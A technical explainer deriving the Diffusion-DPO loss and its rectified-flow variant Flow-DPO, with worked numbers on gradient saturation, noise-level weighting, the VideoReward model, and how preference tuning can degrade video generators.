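$$\Delta_k=\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t_{k-1}}\mid x^w_{t_k},y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t_{k-1}}\mid x^w_{t_k},y)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t_{k-1}}\mid x^l_{t_k},y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t_{k-1}}\mid x^l_{t_k},y)}.$$

The argument of the sigmoid in the path loss is then $\beta$ times the average of $\sum_k \Delta_k$.

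Even if the paths were available, computing this sum for every pair would take a lot of memory and compute. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training on a whole path of 20 to 50 image latents would use more than 100 GB of GPU memory, even with LoRA. Processing the steps one at a time, as DDPO does, would avoid most of that memory use. But a 50-step path would still need 200 forward passes just to compute the sum (50 steps, two clips, two models), compared with four for a single step.

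Jensen's inequality allows training on one step at a time. For a convex function $f$, it states that $f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex. A sum over $N$ steps equals $N$ times the average over a randomly chosen step, so the choice of step can move outside the function, together with the average over the noisy states at that step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{k,\,x^w_{t_k},\,x^l_{t_k}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta N\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k\mid x^w_{t_k},x^l_{t_k}]\big)\Big].$$

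The average that remains inside is over the next, slightly cleaner states. It can stay there because it has a closed form. (The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* first moves this average outside as well and later writes it inside again. Leaving it inside throughout avoids a step where Jensen's inequality would run the wrong way.)

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the path loss, so if training gets the bound down to 0.3, the path loss is at most 0.3. But the bound can be very loose. With two steps and $\beta = 1$, for example, if the first step contributes $+3$ in favour of the winner and the second $-1$, the sum is 2 and the path loss is 0.13. The per-step losses use the doubled values $6$ and $-2$, so they are 0.002 and 2.13, and the bound is their average, 1.06.

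The two sides are equal when every step contributes the same amount. The per-step loss therefore trains the policy to favour the winner at every noise level, even where the loser was better. For example, a winning clip may have better composition but worse texture, and a diffusion model determines composition at high noise and texture at low noise. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* calls the assumption that preference is constant across steps a key limitation of the method, and later variants let the preference vary by step.

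The inequality also doesn't bound the original DPO loss on finished clips. A clip's average path reward is its implicit reward plus a KL term that measures how differently the two models reach it. That term can raise the winner's and loser's rewards by different amounts, so the difference between them can grow or shrink.

### Fresh noise in place of the lost path

One obstacle remains, because the bound still requires noisy states from the policy's own paths to the stored clips. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with states that are easy to make. It takes the stored clip and adds fresh noise, exactly as in pretraining:

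$$x_t^w=\alpha_t x_0^w+\sigma_t\epsilon^w,\qquad x_t^l=\alpha_t x_0^l+\sigma_t\epsilon^l.$$

Adding noise takes almost no computation and works for a clip from any source, including a commercial generator or a camera.

The substitution would be exact if the policy's denoising steps perfectly reversed the noising process for clips the policy generates. A well-trained model with many small steps may come close, but preference tuning changes the model without directly enforcing this reversal. After the substitution, the loss only approximates the bound, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything about the path loss.

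The noising process also supplies the next state. If both the clean clip and the noisy one are known, the slightly cleaner state in between has a Gaussian distribution $q$ with a known mean. For one clip, the average that was left inside the sigmoid becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The policy and the reference model use the same spread at each step, so these two divergences differ only through the distances between means. Each model computes its mean from its noise prediction, and the right-hand side reduces to

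$$-\,\omega_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,y)\|^2\Big),$$

where $\omega_t$ is a positive weight that depends on the noise schedule. A step is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, on average, when the policy predicts the added noise more accurately.

Write $e_\theta^w$ for the policy's squared error on the noisy winner, $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ for the reference model's, and likewise for the loser. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the resulting loss with its weights still visible:

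$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta N\omega_t\big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\text{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big).$$

In practice developers simplify it once more. According to Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, earlier work ignored the weight and treated it as a constant. Li and colleagues fold both $N$ and $\omega_t$ into $\beta$. In the form that Liu and colleagues use as the starting point for Flow-DPO (which replaces the noise errors with velocity errors), the loss is

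$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\text{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\text{ref}}^l)\Big]\right)\right].$$

Like Ho and his co-authors' simplified pretraining loss, this form no longer has the weights that connected it to a likelihood.

Implementations also differ in whether the winner and the loser receive the same noise. Lei and colleagues draw separate noise for each, while Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both to reduce variance. The bound from Jensen's inequality holds either way. Sharing the noise should help because part of the error caused by an unusual sample then affects both clips and cancels when they are compared.

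### What the loss classifies

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) describes DPO as training a binary classifier. In Diffusion-DPO, the classifier receives two noisy clips and predicts which one people preferred. It scores each clip by how much better the policy denoises it than the reference model does. Kang and colleagues call this score an implicit reward for one timestep. The sigmoid turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the clip people preferred.

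For example, let $\beta = 5{,}000$. At some noise level, the reference model has an error of 0.1000 on the winner and 0.1200 on the loser, averaged over the numbers in the latent. After some training, the policy's error on the winner is 0.0998 and its error on the loser is 0.1203. The argument of the sigmoid is

$$-2{,}500\times\big[(0.0998-0.1000)-(0.1203-0.1200)\big]=-2{,}500\times(-0.0005)=1.25.$$

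The implied probability of preferring the winner is $\sigma(1.25) \approx 0.78$, and the loss is $-\log 0.78 \approx 0.25$. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the argument of $\sigma$ was 0, the probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69.

The reference model's errors are necessary for a fair comparison. The loser was harder to denoise from the start, perhaps because it has more fine detail or faster motion. A classifier that used only the policy's errors would therefore have ranked the winner higher before any preference training, and would have ranked the loser higher in pairs where the winner was harder to denoise. Subtracting the reference model's error for each clip removes this difference in difficulty.

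In the example, the policy's error fell slightly on the winner and rose slightly on the loser, and the change on the loser accounts for 0.75 of the 1.25. The loss would be the same if the winner's error had risen to 0.1002 and the loser's to 0.1207. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, which makes likelihood displacement possible.

The changes are also tiny. A 0.2% improvement on the winner and a 0.25% deterioration on the loser raised the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.78. With $\beta = 500$, the same changes would have raised it to only 0.53. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even though $\beta$ multiplies the preference signal in the loss, because the policy needs to change less to reach the same probability.

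A $\beta$ of 5,000 isn't on the same scale as the 0.1 to 0.5 in the earlier examples, because it includes the number of steps as a factor, which is 1,000 in Li and colleagues' code. The scale also depends on whether the code averages the errors over the latent, as in the example, or adds them up, as the formula does. A multiplier of 2,500 on the average error is equivalent to one of about 0.0012 on the summed error for the Wan2.1 clip, and about 0.15 for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion. By this measure, a developer who averages the errors and copies $\beta$ from the image model ties the video model to its reference about 128 times more loosely than the image model is tied to its own.

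### The gradient and when it saturates

Let $z$ be the argument of the sigmoid. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$. The reference model's weights never change, so its errors have no gradient, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\, e_\theta^w-\nabla_\theta\, e_\theta^l\Big)\right].$$

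The last bracket is the gradient of the ordinary pretraining loss on the winner minus its gradient on the loser. A step against it trains the policy to denoise the winner better and the loser worse. The factor in front is the weight of the pair, which depends on how much probability the classifier still gives to the wrong answer. With $\beta = 5{,}000$ it takes these values:

| Loser's error change minus winner's | Argument $z$ | Probability given to the winner | Weight of the pair |
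|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0020 | −5 | 0.007 | 2,483 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1,250 |
| 0.0005 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 557 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | 0.993 | 17 |

The gradient approaches zero when $z$ is large and positive. In the example, a gap of 0.0020 reduces the pair's weight to about 1% of its starting value, and training then concentrates on pairs that the classifier still gets wrong. When $z$ is large and negative, the weight levels off at $\beta/2$. A mislabelled pair can therefore keep nearly full weight for as long as the rest of the data supports the opposite label.

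Saturation slows training on a pair but doesn't stop it, since the weight never reaches zero. If the same clip is always labelled the winner, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Jiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters, four of them preferred, and found that long Diffusion-DPO training made the model overfit and drop some clusters.

The sigmoid is still important because it reduces each pair's weight as the classifier improves. Lai and colleagues' textbook ends its derivation with a simplified loss that drops the logarithm and the sigmoid, leaving the weighted difference between the winner's and the loser's error changes. For each pair, the gradient has the same direction as the full loss's gradient, but the pair's weight no longer falls. The winner's error can't go below zero, while the loser's can grow without limit, so minimising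 this loss for long enough would produce a model that is extremely bad at denoising losers. Jiang and colleagues also remove the sigmoid's weight, but more safely. They train one copy of the model on winners and another on losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and subtract the second copy's predictions from the first's during sampling.

The same $\beta$ also produces different amounts of saturation at different noise levels. Kang and colleagues divided the noise levels into ten intervals, sampled 500 image pairs for each, and found that the implicit rewards were much smaller at the start of generation, when the sample is mostly noise. This is probably because the input is then nearly identical to the noise the model has to predict, so there is little error left to reduce. The classifier therefore stays close to 50% for longer at the levels that determine a clip's overall structure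 than at those that determine its texture. When Kang and colleagues gave the early steps more weight and let the reference model change during training, the average win rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over its untuned version rose from 69.4% to 78.8%, as judged by five automatic scores.

### D3PO and the model's own noisy states

Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (D3PO), by Yang and colleagues, uses almost the same per-step loss, but its noisy states come from real sampling runs. The current model generates two or more images from the same starting noise and saves every intermediate latent. A person compares the finished images. D3PO then trains on the saved steps with the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_k)$, using the exact Gaussian probability of each step.

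This removes the approximation that replaces the path with fresh noise, but it keeps the assumption about constant preferences. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that if people prefer one image, every step that led to it counts as better than the corresponding step of the other. They compare this to game-playing systems that give every move in a won game the same reward.

D3PO's derivation also has a gap. It treats each denoising step as a separate decision and expresses the decision's long-term value as $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The exact formula also has a normalising constant, as in ordinary DPO, but here the constant depends on the current noisy latent as well as the prompt. It cancels at the first step, where both images start from the same noise, but generally not at later steps, where the latents differ. Yang and colleagues omit the constant, so their argument holds strictly only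 for the first step.

D3PO nevertheless worked in experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.5. When an automatic score chose the winners, D3PO came close to DDPO and DPOK, which had access to the score itself. The researchers also tuned the model on human judgements of how well images matched their prompts. In the final comparison over 300 prompts, human raters chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on the preferred images.

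D3PO loses most of DPO's advantages when applied to video. Its human-feedback experiment took ten rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and two new images per prompt. If the 80,000 samples had been five-second clips, people would have had to watch 111 hours of footage, all from versions of the model that training soon replaced. A developer could save the paths and reuse them, since the latents take up little space. But commercial generators don't release their noisy latents, so D3PO couldn't use most of the videos in Liu and colleagues' dataset. Diffusion-DPO can use any of them, but only because of the fresh-noise approximation.

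### Results on image models

Diffusion-DPO quickly became a standard method for image generators. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* reports that Stability AI applied it to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024.

Later papers retested the original Diffusion-DPO checkpoints, which were trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices that users of an image website made between two images. Li and colleagues compared the tuned models with their untuned versions on Pick-a-Pic prompts, using PickScore, a reward model also trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, instead of human judges. The tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 73.2% of comparisons, and the tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model, won 74.5%. Kang and colleagues, also using PickScore, measured 77.8% for the same tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so differences of a few points mean little.

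On Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain fine-tuning on the winners did slightly better than Diffusion-DPO, with a win rate of 74.6%. On SDXL its win rate was only 54.2%, twenty points behind Diffusion-DPO. The images in the collection came from an early version of SDXL and an improved relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both winners and losers were therefore probably better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 could make, so copying the winners was enough to improve it. SDXL could already make images of about that quality, so it had more to learn from the difference between winner and loser than from copying the winners.

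### Diffusion-DPO as forward-KL minimisation

The derivation began with an objective that equals a constant minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and this reverse form averages over the policy's own clips. Li and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO instead approximately minimises the forward form, which averages over the ideal policy's clips.

Their theorem extends the loss from pairs to large groups of samples that the reference model generates for the same prompt. Each sample counts in proportion to $e^{r}$, so better samples count more. As the group grows, the gradient of the path loss becomes the gradient of

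$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^*(\tau\mid y)\,\|\,\hat p_\theta(\tau\mid y)\big),\qquad \hat p^*\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r},\qquad \hat p_\theta\propto p_\theta^{\,\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $\hat p_\theta$ is the policy. The direction is forward because DPO starts with existing samples and adjusts the probability that the policy gives them. If the policy begins to make bad clips unlike anything in the data, those clips never enter the loss. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so it would generate such clips, score them and make them less likely.

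Both forms have the same minimum if the policy can match the ideal distribution exactly, but they differ when it can't. Suppose people like two very different styles, with 60% of the ideal clips in one and 40% in the other, and the policy can only produce a single cluster of similar clips. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy that almost never makes clips in one of the styles, so it favours a broad cluster that covers both and includes poor clips in between. Reverse KL heavily penalises those poor clips, so it favours making only the more common style.

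Li and colleagues reproduced this contrast with a small network and two-dimensional points. Diffusion-DPO moved samples away from the undesirable region but spread them fairly evenly, while their own reverse-KL method, DMPO, concentrated them around the larger of two preferred clusters. They consider DMPO's behaviour better, but that depends on the purpose, because a generator that leaves out 40% of the ideal distribution has lost a lot of variety. Reverse KL can lead to results like the celebrity faces that became alike under DDPO.

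The theorem's conditions also differ from those of real training, which uses two samples with hard labels rather than a very large group, and often takes those samples from other models. Real training also relies on the per-step bound and the fresh-noise approximation, neither of which the theorem covers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO's images scored higher on PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's in 73.4% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, but on SDXL they did so in only 51.5%. The difference would be expected to shrink if larger models come closer to matching the ideal distribution, but Li and colleagues compared their best run with an older released checkpoint, so differences in training could also explain the change.

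## How the loss changes for rectified-flow video models

Diffusion-DPO compares errors in predicted noise, but a rectified-flow model predicts velocity. Flow-DPO, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2025 and published at NeurIPS that year, rewrites the loss in terms of velocity errors, which introduces a factor that depends on the noise level. In their experiments, tuning with this factor made the model worse at following prompts, while tuning without it made the model better.

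### From noise error to velocity error

On the straight line between a clean video and noise, adding $(1-t)\,v$ to $x_t$ gives the noise $x_1$. Using the network's predicted velocity in the same formula gives an estimate of the noise:

$$x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Both start from the same $x_t$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\|x_1-\hat{x}_1\|^2 = (1-t)^2\,\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

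In the earlier one-number video, the clean value is 2, the noise is −1 and the velocity is −3. A quarter of the way from the clean value to the noise, $x_t$ is 1.25. If the network predicts a velocity of −2.6, its estimate of the noise is $1.25 - 0.75 \times 2.6 = -0.7$. The predicted velocity is off by 0.4 and the noise estimate by 0.3, and $0.3^2 = 0.75^2 \times 0.4^2$.

(The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that the network has learned the exact average velocity at each point. The identity doesn't need this. It holds for any network, however badly trained, if the noise estimate is computed from its velocity.)

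Let $u_\theta^w$ be the policy's squared velocity error on the noisy winner, $u_{\text{ref}}^w$ the reference model's, and likewise for the loser. Replacing each noise error in the Diffusion-DPO loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\Big[(u_\theta^w-u_{\text{ref}}^w)-(u_\theta^l-u_{\text{ref}}^l)\Big]\right)\right],\qquad \beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2.$$

The factor $(1-t)^2$ comes outside the brackets because the winner and the loser have the same noise level. In the published pseudocode, they also share a block of noise. Training on this loss moves the policy's velocity towards the winner's line and away from the loser's, relative to the reference model.

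Liu and colleagues then replaced $\beta_t$ with a constant $\beta$, and this version is the one they call Flow-DPO.

### Three candidate weights

The version with $\beta_t$ already departs from the theory, because it starts from the Diffusion-DPO loss, which drops the weight $\omega_t$. Using a constant instead therefore doesn't sacrifice theory for better results.

The original weight can be derived for rectified flow, but the derivation needs a sampler that adds noise, because Euler's method doesn't assign probabilities to denoising paths. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes a "memoryless" noise schedule, which removes a bias caused by the starting noise. With this schedule, the ideal tuned model is the reference model reweighted by $e^r$, as in the DPO derivation. In the limit of many small steps, the path KL divergence puts a weight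 of $1/(t(1-t))$ on the noise error. Multiplying by $(1-t)^2$ converts this to a weight of $(1-t)/t$ on the velocity error.

| Noise level $t$ | Converted from the simplified loss, $(1-t)^2$ | From the path KL divergence, $(1-t)/t$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 |

Neither $\beta_t$ nor the constant matches the middle column. The developer would have gotten the constant by simplifying the loss after converting it to velocity instead of before.

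There is also a practical argument for a constant $\beta$. Rectified-flow pretraining minimises the unweighted velocity error, so a constant $\beta$ makes the preference loss a comparison of pretraining losses, as in Diffusion-DPO for a model that predicts noise. Liu and colleagues cite a similar precedent from Ho and colleagues, who found that dropping the likelihood weights improved image quality.

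### What a small $\beta_t$ does to training

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of $\beta_t$ to its role as the strength of the KL penalty. Near pure noise, $\beta_t$ is close to zero, so the penalty does little to keep the policy close to the reference model. They argue that training therefore prioritises high noise levels and overfits there, which leads to reward hacking.

But $\beta_t$ also multiplies the gradient. Each pair has weight $\frac{\beta_t}{2}(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the argument of the sigmoid. At the start of training $z$ is zero everywhere, so with the paper's setting of $\beta = 500$, the weight is about 101 at $t = 0.1$ and 1.25 at $t = 0.9$. With a constant $\beta$ it is 125 at both. The schedule with $\beta_t$ therefore initially gives high noise levels much less weight than a constant $\beta$ does.

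The looser pull at high noise levels matters later in training. For the classifier to give the winner a probability of 88%, the gap between the two error changes must be about 0.01 at $t = 0.1$, but 0.8 at $t = 0.9$. The loss therefore saturates first at low noise levels and keeps pushing the policy away from the reference model at high ones. Even so, the weight at $t = 0.9$ reaches the weight at $t = 0.1$ only once the classifier gives the winner about 99.4% at $t = 0.1$.

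Whether training saturates the sigmoid depends on whether the code averages or sums the squared errors over the latent. With averaging, changes the size of those in the earlier example are far too small to saturate it at $\beta = 500$. The published pseudocode sums the errors, and over a latent with millions of numbers the same changes would saturate the sigmoid completely.

The results are more consistent with the $\beta_t$ loss neglecting high noise levels than with it overfitting at them. Liu and colleagues trained on the average of three scores, for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. On the VideoGen-Eval prompts, the model tuned with $\beta_t$ beat the untuned model in 88.4% of comparisons on visual quality and 91.2% on motion quality, but only 28.1% on text alignment. When they steered the untuned model during sampling with a reward for only visual and motion quality,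 the figures were 86.4%, 93.2% and 26.7%. The $\beta_t$ model therefore performed much like a model given no reward for text alignment. This would make sense if the prompt mostly affects what appears in the clip and where, because the model determines those at high noise levels.

When text alignment was the only goal, the $\beta_t$ model did learn it, but this also looks like slow learning: it won 56.0% of comparisons on the same prompts, against 65.5% with a constant $\beta$. Slow learning doesn't explain the high motion score as well, because large movements are probably also settled early. That score may reflect steadier frames, which VideoReward's motion score also covers.

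The two effects can combine because the model uses the same weights at every noise level. Updates driven by low noise also change the predictions at high noise, where a small $\beta_t$ barely penalises the damage. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation on their project page, that a varying $\beta$ trains the noise levels unevenly.

They also compared the constant $\beta$ with $\beta_t$ at several values of $\beta$, training for text alignment only, and the constant did better at every value. (*VideoAlign*, a set of Chinese-language reading notes on the paper, gives the range as 100 to 8,000.) This rules out the simplest objection, that $\beta_t$ did worse because it averages a third of $\beta$. It doesn't show whether the weaker pull toward the reference model or the smaller gradient was responsible, since changing $\beta$ changes both. A developer could test them separately by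 keeping $\beta_t$ inside the sigmoid and dividing the whole loss by $(1-t)^2$. The noise levels would then start with equal weight, but the pull at high noise would still be weak.

Kang and colleagues' image experiments give some support for this, because the change that improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 included extra weight on the early, high-noise steps.

### The preference data

The preference data contains 108,000 clips, each three to six seconds long, from 12 text-to-video models. Six of the models date from 2023 or January 2024, including Runway's Gen-2 and Pika 1.0. The other six, which supplied most of the clips, came out between March and September 2024 and include Luma, Gen-3 and two versions of Kuaishou's Kling.

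Liu and colleagues always paired clips from two different models. Three annotators judged each of the 182,000 pairs on all three criteria, and another reviewer settled disagreements. They kept 13,000 pairs for validation, with prompts that never appear in the training data.

A drawback of pairing videos from different models for DPO is that if one model usually wins, its typical colours and camera movements become associated with winning, whether or not anyone likes them. The data was also off-policy for the model that Liu and colleagues tuned, an internal one-billion-parameter research model that is not among the 12.

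### VideoReward

VideoReward adds score outputs to Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it in about 72 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the compute needed to generate the clips.

The team made three design choices and tested each. The first was to learn from comparisons rather than ratings. People can notice differences between two clips side by side even when both deserve the same rating. The annotators had also rated every clip from 1 to 5, so the team could train both kinds of model on the same clips. On a separate benchmark, excluding ties, the model trained on comparisons agreed with people's overall preference in 72.6% of pairs, compared with 70.2% for the model trained on ratings.

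The second choice was to learn from ties, which developers who use the plain Bradley-Terry model usually discard. In the extension that Liu and colleagues used, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967,

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta\,e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\text{ beats }A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta\,e^{r_A}},$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. (The paper prints the first formula with $\theta$ on the wrong term, which would cap A's chance of winning at 20%.) With their setting of $\theta = 5$, a three-point lead gives an 80% chance of winning (95% in the plain model), a 19% chance of a tie and a 1% chance of losing.

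Training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together. The plain model was trained without such pairs, and it often gave very different scores to clips that people considered equal. Training on ties raised accuracy, with ties counted, from 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion, but overall accuracy barely changed.

The third choice is where the model reads out its scores. In a language model, each position has access only to the input before it. VideoReward has one special token per score. The tokens for visual and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those two scores. The text-alignment token comes after the prompt. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues say that this avoids prompt bias, where the same clip could get a different visual score for a different prompt. With this design, motion accuracy without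 ties rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, while accuracy on visual quality fell slightly.

The benchmark for these tests has about 26,500 pairs of clips from 12 generators, and annotators also chose the better clip overall. Excluding ties, VideoReward's average score agreed with their choice in 73.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. VisionReward, the best of the three rival reward models in the January 2025 comparison, reached 67.6%. On GenAI-Bench, which has two-second clips from mostly older generators, VideoReward reached 72.9% and VisionReward 72.4%.

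### Flow-DPO against two ways of imitating good clips

For the tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues relabelled each pair using VideoReward's average score. They trained for one pass over the data, in batches of 64, on 16 GPUs. This took fewer than 2,900 updates, none of which required the policy to generate a new clip.

They compared Flow-DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winners and with reward-weighted regression, neither of which has losers to move away from. Reward-weighted regression starts from the same ideal policy as DPO, $p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and fits the model to it by weighted imitation:

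$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x_0\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\beta}}{Z(y)}\,\log p_\theta(x_0\mid y)\right].$$

The log-probability is again unavailable, so the denoising error replaces it. Liu and colleagues also dropped $Z(y)$, $\beta$ and the factor $(1-t)^2$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0,y)}\,\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2\right].$$

They first rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a clip one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 2.7 and a clip one standard deviation below gets 0.37. Every weight is positive, so the model still learns to imitate bad clips, only less strongly. Omitting $Z(y)$, which cancels in DPO, also gives an easy prompt whose clips all score well more weight than a hard prompt. The average is taken over clips from other generators, so the model learns to imitate a reweighted version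 of their output rather than of the reference model's.

Each win rate below is the share of VideoGen-Eval prompts for which VideoReward scored the tuned model's clip higher than the untuned model's. Each model also has its own VBench total.

| Method | VBench total | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 83.19 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.31 | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
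| Reward-weighted regression | 82.27 | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| Flow-DPO with $\beta_t$ | 80.90 | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO with constant $\beta$ | 83.41 | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

Flow-DPO with a constant $\beta$ was the only method that improved all three scores without lowering the VBench total. Its small VBench gain came from the score for how well videos match the prompt. The score for visual and motion quality fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, even though the tuned model won by wide margins on both qualities under VideoReward.

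Liu and colleagues also wrote a set of harder prompts with two subjects and unusual actions, such as a talking apple and a singing banana hosting a talent show. On these, constant-$\beta$ Flow-DPO again beat the two imitation methods on text alignment, scoring 73.2% against 57.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 55.7% for reward-weighted regression. It scored lowest on motion, at 71.4% against 76.1% and 78.9% respectively. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 71 prompts, so a gap of seven points would amount to five or six clips.

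### VideoReward as teacher and judge

Liu and colleagues deliberately used VideoReward both to label the training pairs and to pick the winners in the test. This is fair for comparing algorithms, since every method was trained on labels from the same model and evaluated by it. But the win rates measure how well each method learned VideoReward's preferences, including the ones that people don't share.

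VBench was not used in the labelling, so it gives more independent evidence. The model trained with the constant scores 2.5 points higher on VBench than the one trained with $\beta_t$. Liu and colleagues also observed severe reward hacking in the $\beta_t$ model's videos.

The first version of the paper reports a human evaluation comparing the constant-$\beta$ model with the untuned one on 400 VideoGen-Eval prompts. Both models started from the same noise. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They judged the tuned model better overall in 44.0% of cases and the untuned one in 27.0%, and called the rest ties. These numbers come from the *VideoAlign* notes, which transcribe the paper's chart. The notes miscopy a few entries in another table, but these percentages all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 400.

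| Criterion | People preferred tuned | People preferred untuned | Tuned share without ties | VideoReward's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 31.8% | 21.0% | 60% | 91.0% |
| Motion quality | 35.5% | 32.2% | 52% | 81.0% |
| Text alignment | 29.5% | 22.2% | 57% | 68.3% |

In the human comparison, the tuned model won overall on 176 prompts and lost on 108, so the overall improvement is real. On motion it won 142 to 129, which could easily be chance, yet VideoReward scored it higher four times out of five. This is partly because VideoReward never produces a tie, so it also counts differences too small for people to care about. Leaving out the ties only partly corrects for this. A developer who had looked only at the automatic win rates would still have expected a large improvement in motion, when people noticed little or none.

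This human evaluation didn't include supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression or the $\beta_t$ version. The ranking of the methods therefore rests on VideoReward and VBench.

### An earlier failure on a flow model

*Adjoint Matching* (2024), by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, introduced a reward-gradient method for flow and diffusion models. It also adapted Diffusion-DPO to a flow-based image generator, before Flow-DPO was published. Liu and colleagues report that the DPO-tuned model did worse than the same model without tuning.

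They attribute this to the schedule that direct derivation produces, which holds the policy more tightly to the reference model at low noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because too strong a penalty should by itself lead to too little improvement rather than a worse model. In their own experiment, the $\beta_t$ model also scored 2.3 points below the untuned one on VBench. A better candidate is the high-noise end of the schedule, where the policy can drift while getting little useful training.

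That makes the schedule a plausible cause of the earlier failure, but Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the image experiment with a constant $\beta$. The image experiment used a different generator and different preference data, and either could also have made DPO fail.

### Why they tuned with LoRA

Liu and colleagues warn that, even with a constant $\beta$, training with Flow-DPO for too long seriously damaged video quality while the scores it was meant to improve kept rising. Tuning all the weights could also degrade the model or make it collapse. They therefore used LoRA of rank 64 on the attention layers, with a low learning rate and one pass over the data.

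LoRA restricts which changes the model can make, but the loss still rewards widening the gap between winner and loser. A further suggested safeguard is to add ordinary training on high-quality videos to the preference training, which would directly penalise the policy for getting worse at denoising good clips.

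## Where preference training fails

Liu and colleagues found that preference training can damage a video model. Later work found the same and identified two separate causes. The DPO loss measures only the gap between the preferred and rejected clips, so it can fall while the model gets worse at modeling both. Annotators also usually judge each clip as a whole, which can teach the model to give up one quality, such as lively motion, for another.

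### How the winner can get worse

In the earlier example with $\beta = 5{,}000$, the loss is the same 0.25 whether the winner's and loser's errors rise by 0.0002 and 0.0007 or by 0.0100 and 0.0105, because both pairs differ by 0.0005. The second pair would leave the model 10% worse at denoising the clip that people preferred, which is an example of likelihood displacement.

The gradient includes a term that lowers the winner's error, so it may seem odd that the error can rise. It can because the same weights process both clips. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the policy's errors on the winner and the loser. Apart from a common factor, a DPO step moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w-g_l)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. To first order, the errors change by

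$$\text{winner: } -\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \text{loser: } +\eta\big(\|g_l\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big).$$

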